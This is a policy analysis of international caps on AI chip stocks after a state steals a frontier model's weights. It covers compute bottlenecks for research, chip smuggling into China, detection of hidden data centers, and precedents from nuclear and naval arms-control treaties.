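Researchers find better methods by trying ideas on computers, so a state with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. How much this slows it down depends on how well its researchers can replace experiments with reasoning. A careful researcher can pick the most promising tests and run them at small scale. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations look bad at small scale but good at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation can prevent researchers from discovering a method as well as from using it.

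Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and research computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and many more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage holds back research no matter how many researchers there are.

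The two versions of the model gave opposite answers. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computation, this implied strong substitution between computing and researchers, with an elasticity of 2.58. But leading models also grew, so each experiment near the frontier needed more computation. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computation for research as for training.

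The difference matters if B uses M as a researcher. Suppose M's agents multiply B's research labor by ten while the chips for experiments stay the same. If labor and computing start out equally important, an elasticity of 2.58 gives B about 4.6 times as much effective research, and an elasticity of zero gives it no more than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that lies in between:

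software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With this formula, ten times the labor gives about 3.5 times the progress.

But M's agents also need chips. If B uses 5,500 of its 10,000 chips to run agents, it can run about 55,000 agents. The other 4,500 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP a day, enough for about 155 daily experiments of 10^21 FLOP, each a hundred-thousandth the size of M's training run. About 350 agents would have to share each experiment. B could run thousands of smaller tests instead, but their results are the most likely to be misleading.

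This makes the cap more effective than the dispute over substitution suggests. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, as in Greenblatt's formula, halving both inputs halves research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution. If agents do nearly all the work, both inputs come from the same stock of chips, so cutting the cap to a tenth cuts research effort to a tenth. Progress would fall by less than that, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work. B's human researchers would also reduce the cap's effect.

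The elasticity matters more as time passes. If better software lets each chip run more agents, B's research labor grows while its number of chips stays fixed. Research could then keep speeding up if the elasticity is well above 1, but would soon stall for lack of experiments if it is near zero.

Weights and chips contribute to research in different ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the amount of research an AI system does per unit of computation from the share of research tasks that only people can do. Stealing M immediately reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. IFP describes one project in which that share already looked small. Anthropic's models improved the result on an open problem in AI safety by 97% in about the time two human researchers took to improve it by 23%. But IFP also finds only limited evidence that such work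 has sped up AI progress overall.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes a METR study of Anthropic that provides some of that evidence. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

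But Anthropic could buy more chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more computing for experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% when he counts this added computing. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labor and computing doubles progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by about 46%. A state at its chip ceiling could increase only its labor and would get the smaller gain, so Tadepalli favors rules that restrict research computing. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

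Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if human labor and training computation stopped growing, which is close to B's situation under a cap. They calculate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, though it has been rising. At 9%, improvement on a fixed stock of chips would continue but gradually slow.

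Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks fixed hardware would hold back progress only a little more than current figures imply. He accepts that companies overstate their gains by testing new methods in ever larger runs. But they probably compare each model with the last one, so only a short period of growth distorts each measurement. In his hypothetical example, a gain of about 3.3-fold shrinks to 2.5-fold when run size stays fixed. This adjustment corrects the measured value of new methods but leaves open how many B could discover with few chips.

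A cap probably slows research, since agents and experiments compete for the same chips, but nobody can yet say by how much. The effect would be weaker if only some states had a cap, because B could read or steal what the states without one discovered.

### Lowering the cap over time

A treaty could offset more efficient methods by lowering the cap on chips each year. The table starts with a million H100-equivalents, assumes that efficiency rises sixfold a year, and gives the equivalent stocks in today's chips.

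| Rule | Actual chips after three years | Equivalent after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ceiling | 1 million | 6 million | 36 million | 216 million |
| Retire a fifth of the original stock each year | 400,000 | 4.8 million | 22 million | 86 million |
| Halve the ceiling each year | 125,000 | 3 million | 9 million | 27 million |
| Cut it to a sixth each year | about 4,600 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

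Retiring old chips without replacing them is the mildest rule and does little. Halving the ceiling every year lengthens the time B's equivalent stock takes to grow tenfold from about 15 months to 25. Only the last rule stops that growth, and no government would readily agree to scrap more than 99% of its AI chips in three years. Ordinary services would shrink less than this figure suggests, because inference also becomes more efficient. If each chip could do nine times as much work of today's quality after a year, the sixth of the chips that remained would still provide one and a half times today's services. But a country following this rule would fall far behind the services its people saw elsewhere, unless every state followed the same schedule.

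A schedule written in advance would also probably be wrong. If the treaty assumed a sixfold annual gain and the true gain were threefold, each state's equivalent stock would needlessly halve every year. If the true gain were twentyfold, the stock would more than triple every year.

The parties could instead ask a technical body to measure progress and adjust the ceiling. The body would need to know the best methods in use, but laboratories would have a strong incentive to hide them, since reporting a breakthrough would mean fewer chips for their country. Public test scores are a poor substitute. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. That error rate is tolerable for deciding when to hold a review but far too high for making automatic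 cuts to the ceiling.

A third approach is to start with a cap low enough to last. If the parties wanted a model like M to keep requiring at least 289 days' work for three years, they would have to start at 46 chips with a sixfold annual gain, or 370 with a threefold one. Both caps are far below what any state would accept. A more realistic treaty would cut the cap moderately each year, review the cuts annually and treat the cap as a way to buy time.

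Fixed thresholds for training runs weaken in the same way, and faster than the MIRI draft's threefold annual rate implies if the higher estimates are right. At the threefold rate, a developer could train a model as good as M within a 10^24 FLOP limit after about four years. At a sixfold rate, this would take about two years and seven months, and at a twentyfold rate about a year and a half. Vladimir Nesov guessed, in a reply to backslashN, that new methods cut the computation for a given model about threefold in 2026 alone. Lowering a threshold is much easier than lowering a cap because nobody has to scrap hardware. But B would keep every model it has already trained or stolen and all the chips it runs them on, whereas a lower cap would reduce how much B can do with each model.

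## Smuggled and hidden chips

A chip-stock cap restricts only the chips that inspectors know about. A state can build a covert stock by smuggling chips in, hiding some of the chips it makes, or leaving old chips out of its first declaration. If it has stolen a model, it can run that model on the hidden chips immediately. The best evidence on how many chips can go uncounted comes from US export controls, which have barred most sales of the fastest AI chips to China since 2022.

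### Routes into China

C4ADS, an American research organization, traces illicit networks through public records. Its September 2026 report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership data to work out how restricted Nvidia chips reach China.

Universities and research institutes buy some restricted chips directly. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they acquired at least 56, worth $1.7 million, which sellers had bundled into much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Other chips pass through third countries. Kondi found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 each, about the price of a server with eight H100s. The report also examines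 Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed has a complex ownership structure, and its owners may have ties to China.

The chips in the first two groups would barely fill one small data center. Kondi counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention and says the findings almost certainly understate the real volume, so they are better evidence of the routes than of the quantity. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the routes partly to gaps in the rules, such as unresolved screening requirements for overseas chip factories and resale by companies outside China.

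Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a supply network of 374 companies. Many of the records named Nvidia products. The buyers had little reason to hide their purchases, because selling these chips is legal inside China. A treaty would require China to ban such sales, and investigators would then probably lose much of this paper trail.

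Customs officers stop some shipments. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that in June 2026 Malaysian officers found 72 servers in the airport's free trade zone, bound for another Asian country.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The 660,000 estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

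The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of these. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. In the other, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Treaty inspectors would likewise compare import records with the chips on site.

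Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the total, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. But it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, which is the main reason for the wide range. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each one sells, and gives about 700,000. It builds on work by CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers mentioned implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, also started from CNAS's work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The estimates therefore share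 some assumptions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they were independent.

Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or fewer after including the cost of the rest of the server.

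If B had a ceiling of 1 million H100-equivalents, a covert stock of 660,000 would add two-thirds to it. The Chinese figures are only a rough guide to how many chips might be hidden under a treaty. Inspectors inside China could catch much of what American investigators cannot see from abroad. But a government that wanted to cheat would have warehouses, security services and perhaps chip factories of its own, which most smugglers lack.

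### Why new chips are easier to track

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of hardware agreements into three problems. Inspectors have to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find any chips hidden elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

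Monitored sites are the easiest to control because inspectors who suspect a violation can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to control because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If inspectors at these companies lost track of production, governments could halt it.

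No such checkpoint exists for chips already in use. Some have passed through several resellers, and each sale may have introduced errors into the records. But if inspectors controlled all new chips, they would need to search for old ones only once, when the treaty began. Any chips they missed would wear out and not be replaced.

However, even a concentrated industry can lose track of its products. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies from TSMC. Huawei also stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after news of planned export controls leaked nearly six months early. A treaty would therefore have to track dies and memory as well as finished chips, and negotiations would give every state warning to stockpile them.

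### What satellites and power meters can find

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment at a large site is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. Below that size, the sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings.

| H100s at the site | Power | What an observer sees | Similar sites |
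|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on an unusually small building | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers |
| 100 | about 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus millions of other commercial customers in the United States |

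The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, which tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. This is enough evidence to show that large sites are detectable, but not to establish the smallest size that inspectors could find. Intelligence agencies may do better than this program.

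The limit also depends on power rather than the number of chips. If a new chip did twice as much arithmetic per watt as an H100, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records could help inspectors find hidden AI data centers, which draw a high, steady load. But so do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and cold-storage warehouses, and a state that wanted to hide a site could generate its own power. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment can reveal an underground site, but inspectors have to place them nearby, so they must already know roughly where to look. Chips in storage produce no heat or vibration. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running, assuming installation takes three months.

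Public research has located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The researchers looked only for large sites, so a thorough search would find many more. They could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and they attributed 1.12 million of those to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for worldwide, which puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

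By one estimate, if a state actively conceals its chips, inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The range is very uncertain because few researchers have studied deliberate concealment.

People may be harder to conceal than buildings. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 63%, but if 50 people know, it is 5%. The real chances might be much lower, because a state would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families.

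Uncounted phones and laptops are a smaller problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would require linking together 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could assemble that many secretly.

### Covert chips under a low ceiling

A covert stock matters more when the declared ceiling is low:

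total stock ÷ declared ceiling = 1 + covert stock ÷ declared ceiling

The table assumes that B holds as many declared chips as its ceiling allows. If B also hides 100,000 chips, its total stock is 10% above a ceiling of 1 million, but 11 times a ceiling of 10,000.

| Covert stock (H100-equivalents) | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 times the ceiling | 1.1 times | 1.01 times |
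| 100,000 | 11 times | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 660,000 | 67 times | 7.6 times | 1.7 times |

The parties could choose a ceiling based on how many chips a state could hide. If they wanted hidden chips to add no more than 10% to a state's permitted stock, the ceiling would have to be at least ten times the largest number a state could hide. If inspectors could rule out hidden stocks above 10,000 chips, a ceiling of 100,000 would be enforceable and still low enough to matter. If a state could hide 100,000, the ceiling would have to be at least 1 million.

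This conflicts with the aim of keeping B from improving M. If the ceiling were about 100 chips, low enough to slow heavy post-training, B could double its stock by hiding a single container of chips. Raising the ceiling makes hidden chips less important relative to declared stocks, but it doesn't reduce the work they can do. At ten agents per chip, 100,000 hidden chips could run a million of M's agents whatever the ceiling.

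B's hidden chips are immediately useful because B has stolen M. Without the theft, B would have to train a model first. That would take 100,000 chips about 29 days if B already had A's methods and data, and much longer if B had to develop them.

The theft also makes the chips easier to hide. For a large training run, B would want them in one building, which would need conspicuous cooling, but running M takes only two servers per copy. B could spread its 100,000 chips over 1,000 sites with 100 chips each. Each site would look like an air-conditioned container and could run about 1,000 agents.

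Spreading the chips out has disadvantages for B, because more people would have to know about them and inspectors would have more sites to find. If the 1,000 hidden sites were among 10,000 data centers that inspectors could visit without warning, 22 random visits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the sites were among a million ordinary commercial buildings, inspectors would need about 2,300 visits for the same chance. The treaty would have to let inspectors enter undeclared buildings. One discovery might lead them to other sites through serial numbers or staff.

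### Monitored stocks or a dismantled industry

If covert chips matter less when declared stocks are large, drastic cuts to the world's chips could make cheating more rewarding. Commenters debated this in response to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario's main plan, the United States and China keep large numbers of chips under joint monitoring.

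Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. With 20 million chips in the world, 1.5% is 300,000. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of a podcast on the plan, likewise put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centers that states could declare. Both percentages are far higher than the 15% that public research has located, but they assume that governments can use the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. No government has yet tried such a search.

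One commenter asked why governments willing to go so far would not dismantle the chip industry instead. They could destroy many existing chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines. The commenter expected that if the treaty later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, similarly proposes buying back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above their normal price. Buying 100,000 H100s at twice the normal price would cost about $6 billion. That might persuade private owners and smugglers to sell, but a government hiding chips for its own use would not. The essay acknowledges that the effort would miss some chips, and that dismantling would work less well the longer governments waited.

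An *AI 2040* author replied that dismantling might be as good as the group's plan or better, but raised the problem of covert chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage if others held large monitored stocks. Without those stocks, the project might improve its methods by a factor of ten or a hundred over a decade and come within a few years of automating AI research, while everyone else made no progress.

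The commenter was less worried, arguing that governments that had destroyed their own chip industries would probably be too afraid of AI to run a secret project. The commenter also put the chance that spies would expose such a project at over 70%. Most of the hidden chips would break within about five years. A secret AI would have no large computing clusters or robot factories to take over, so a state that wanted to turn its lead into military power would have to build them where others could see them. Large monitored stocks could be more dangerous, because a cheater with a better AI might seize a few percent of them. Three percent of 20 million chips is 600,000, six times the secret project's own stock.

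Another commenter objected that fear would not prevent cheating. Two rivals who thought AI was very dangerous would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly going above it.

The ratio is correct, but it measures only how large a secret project is compared with its rivals. Whether the project can achieve anything depends partly on how quickly better methods make up for worn-out chips. If a fifth of the original 100,000 chips broke each year, 40,000 would be left after three years. With a threefold annual gain in efficiency, those could do the work of about 1.1 million chips using today's methods. The project would have to discover or steal the better methods, though, and there would be fewer to steal in a world without large laboratories.

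The same applies to stolen models. If A keeps training under joint monitoring, B can steal each new model and run it on hidden chips. If A stops, B can steal only what already exists, but it can start its secret project with M instead of spending years catching up. Dismantling would therefore work best before anyone has trained a model that would be dangerous in the hands of a state with 100,000 chips.

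### Counting chips and monitoring their use

Both kinds of limit require inspectors to know where the chips are, but a training-run limit also requires them to know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying rules on AI use into checking that declared uses follow the rules, accounting for everything that known data centers do, and making sure nobody has hidden chips. A simple stock cap replaces the first two tasks with a count of the chips.

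| Inspectors' task | Chip-stock cap | Training-run limit |
|---|---|---|
| At known sites | Count and identify the chips from time to time | Keep a record of what the chips did |
| Access to code, data and weights | Not needed | Needed to audit a run |
| Chips in storage | Count toward the ceiling | Matter only once someone installs them |
| Hidden chips | Break the rule if they take the total over the ceiling | Break the rule only if they carry out a forbidden run |

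The tools for counting chips are also closer to ready than the tools for monitoring their use. Inspectors can read serial numbers, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively simple to set up. To monitor use, they propose security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. States could probably get around all three of these monitoring tools until researchers solved many technical problems.

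The rules that the *AI 2040* plan would impose on companies differ in the same way. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, much as American factories and pharmacies do for controlled drugs. Only sites that train AI would also have to publish the size of their runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed. The extra equipment would probably be affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of under $10 billion initially, then 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center.

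Counting chips is less intrusive at each site, but inspectors may have to visit more sites. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP could nearly ignore an isolated site with 10,000 H100s. Under a ceiling of 1 million chips, they would have to count its chips, because 100 such sites would reach the limit. Some of these sites would belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies, which might refuse to let foreign inspectors in even to count.

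The lower the limit on training runs, the fewer hidden chips a state needs to break it. At 40% utilization, a state would need about 79,000 hidden H100s to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, close to the most that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might conceal. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take only about 79, which would fit in a container. A strict limit on training runs is therefore as vulnerable to hidden chips as a low stock cap.

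A stock cap also requires a more exact chip count than a training-run limit does. Missing a few chips in a building matters little for a training-run limit if inspectors already monitor all the work there, but under a cap, small errors add up across a country. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that inconsistent data had inflated its public estimate of the world's chips by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Inspectors with access to the buildings should do better, but negotiators would still have to decide how large a discrepancy counts as a violation.

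## What earlier arms treaties show about limiting stocks and limiting tests

States have stolen weapon designs, and they have signed treaties limiting either what they could test or what they could hold. In the best-known thefts, the state that stole the design still had to produce nuclear material, which took years.

### The Soviet bomb and the supply of plutonium

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, spied for the Soviet Union. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a history on the Atomic Archive site. The Soviet Union tested its copy of the bomb on August 29, 1949, almost four years later.

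Much of that time went into making plutonium. Soviet scientists started a small experimental reactor in December 1946, but the Nuclear Museum says they did not get a production reactor working satisfactorily until the fall of 1948. *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an encyclopedia article, dates the first plutonium metal to mid-1949, shortly before the test. An unsigned account on the site Weapons and Warfare attributes an eighteen-month delay to reactor problems. It is a weak source for the exact figure, but the historian David Holloway, in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, also mentions start-up problems at the reactor.

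Uranium was scarce too. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2% (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). The American and British governments bought control of foreign mines and restricted exports of equipment, in effect trying to cap a rival's stock without its consent. The CIA relied largely on the supply of ore to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb. Five days before the 1949 test, it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

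The shortage was real, but the analysts overestimated it. They had no direct evidence of deposits that the Soviet Union was mining in the Urals. They trusted prewar geological surveys and discounted a good clue from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany. The source reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Such calcium helps extract uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied production of up to 60 tons of metal a month. A treaty body that estimated a state's chips only from export records could make the same mistake.

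Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports Holloway's view that espionage saved the Soviet project months or even years. By the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built its first bomb in 1951 or 1952 without espionage, rather than in 1949. The theft therefore saved two or three years, but the Soviet Union still needed nearly four years to make material for the bomb and build it. The effects of espionage and material supply are hard to separate, because the project's scientific director used the stolen reports to choose lines of research and may have reached plutonium sooner as a result.

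Fuchs also told Moscow how few bombs the United States had. It had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin. The American monopoly on the design was less useful while the stock was small.

### Khan's centrifuge designs

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope a bomb needs. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan had 16 days of unsupervised access to advanced German designs in 1974. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

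*Basics of gas centrifuge uranium enrichment* (2017), a blog post that quotes Feroz Khan's history of the Pakistani bomb, describes the work that remained once engineers had the blueprints. They needed special materials such as maraging steel, which is extremely strong. They had to balance a rotor almost perfectly so that it could spin about 100,000 times a minute, then do the same for a cascade (a connected group) of about 3,000 machines. A. Q. Khan's list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the blueprints.

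Other buyers had more trouble. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes how Iraq could not make maraging-steel rotors and hired a company that could not make them to specification either. Libya reportedly paid Khan's network more than $100 million. It ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges, each with about 100 parts, and received blueprints for a bomb, but it gave up its program in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, Matthew Bunn of Harvard said, "There is no secret to making a nuclear bomb," and added that the hard part is getting the material.

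The table compares these cases with B's theft of M. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives the dates for Iran, another of Khan's customers.

| Recipient | What it obtained | What it still had to make | First major result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Plan of the plutonium bomb, October 1945 | Reactors, plutonium and the bomb | Test, August 1949 | Nearly 4 years |
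| Pakistan | Centrifuge blueprints, December 1975 | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Enough uranium for a weapon, mid-1980s | About 10 years |
| Iran | Centrifuge blueprints and parts, 1987 | Most of the centrifuges | First complete cascade, April 2006 | About 19 years |
| B | M's weights | Nothing, if it already has two servers of H100s | M running | Hours |

Iran kept its program secret for most of the 19 years and later paused it for negotiations, so engineering explains only part of that time. A centrifuge design is more like a leaked training method than a leaked model, because the recipient still has to build something with it.

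### Limits on tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each side could test only at declared sites. As FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* explains, they also agreed to exchange data on the local geology and some past explosions, since the same explosion produces different seismic signals in different rock. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

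For years neither side ratified the treaty, so they measured each other's tests from a distance. American estimates in the 1980s were accurate to about a factor of two, so a test at the 150-kiloton limit could be measured as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, and the Reagan administration alleged a likely violation. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed such claims to a failure to allow for differences between the two countries' test sites. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on on-site inspections for tests planned above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of the blast for those planned above 50.

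Inspectors would find it even harder to measure training runs from a distance, because training produces no shock wave. The threshold also did not restrict older weapons. The United States kept the B53, a nine-megaton bomb 60 times as powerful as the largest permitted test, until 1997.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. According to the CTBTO (2026), the organization that prepares for its entry into force, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified, including the United States, Russia and China. But states have carried out ten tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. Over 90% of the organization's 337 planned monitoring facilities are running. They detect shock waves in the ground, sound in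 the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. On-site inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force.

Very small tests can escape this network. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) calculated that the stations running in 2007 would detect 90% of 90-ton explosions in favorable rock. A state that wanted a 90% chance of avoiding detection would have to stay below about 35 tons, and its chance of avoiding detection in three such tests would be 73%. It could also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to help detect this technique, which China allegedly uses. China and Russia deny President Trump's accusations of testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal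 to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume tests.

The National Research Council concluded that under a test ban, states can deploy with confidence only designs within the range of those already tested. But it noted that a state could develop more advanced weapons without testing if it received a previously tested design. Its study did not cover espionage, but a stolen design would have the same effect. A test ban therefore slows a state that designs its own weapons much more than one that steals a proven design, just as a training-run limit slows A more than B. A test ban also does not limit how many weapons a state builds. China has not officially tested since 1996 but has greatly enlarged its arsenal.

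### A cap on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers that each of five powers could keep. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so Japan's total was enough for nine ships of the largest size and the American total was enough for 15. If Japan had stolen the plans of the best American battleship, it could have built better ships, but still no more than nine of the largest size.

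The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. It listed the ships to scrap by name and required each navy to tell the others the dimensions of new ones. Foreign naval attachés could count battleships because each spent years in a shipyard, but weight was harder to check. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked in Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found it was well over the 10,000 tons allowed for a cruiser.

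A legal loophole mattered more, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not their total tonnage. The navies competed to build large cruisers until a 1930 treaty capped the American, British and Japanese totals. Japan resented its lower ratio, as China might resent a frozen ratio of chips. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Within a year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

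### A cap on centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers is a closer precedent for a chip cap, because Iran already knew how to enrich uranium. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and, for the first ten years, allowed only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride gas, down from about 10 tons. It also could not enrich uranium beyond 3.67% during that time, a level suitable for power reactors, whereas weapons typically use about 90%.

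The time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb follows the same kind of formula as the time to train a model:

time = separative work ÷ (centrifuges × separative work per centrifuge per year)

Separative work units measure the effort needed to enrich uranium. By Wood and colleagues' formula, making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units. If each of Iran's basic centrifuges did 0.9 units a year, 19,000 of them would need about three and a half months, and 5,060 would need almost 13 months. The negotiators wanted at least a year of warning.

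The limit on enriched uranium was necessary because a large stock would have given Iran a shortcut to a bomb. Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90%, but the permitted 300 kilograms was only about a quarter of what Iran would have needed for a bomb. Stolen weights are a similar shortcut. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. Inspectors could not find and remove every copy of M, so a chip cap can limit the equivalent of Iran's centrifuges but not the equivalent of its uranium stock.

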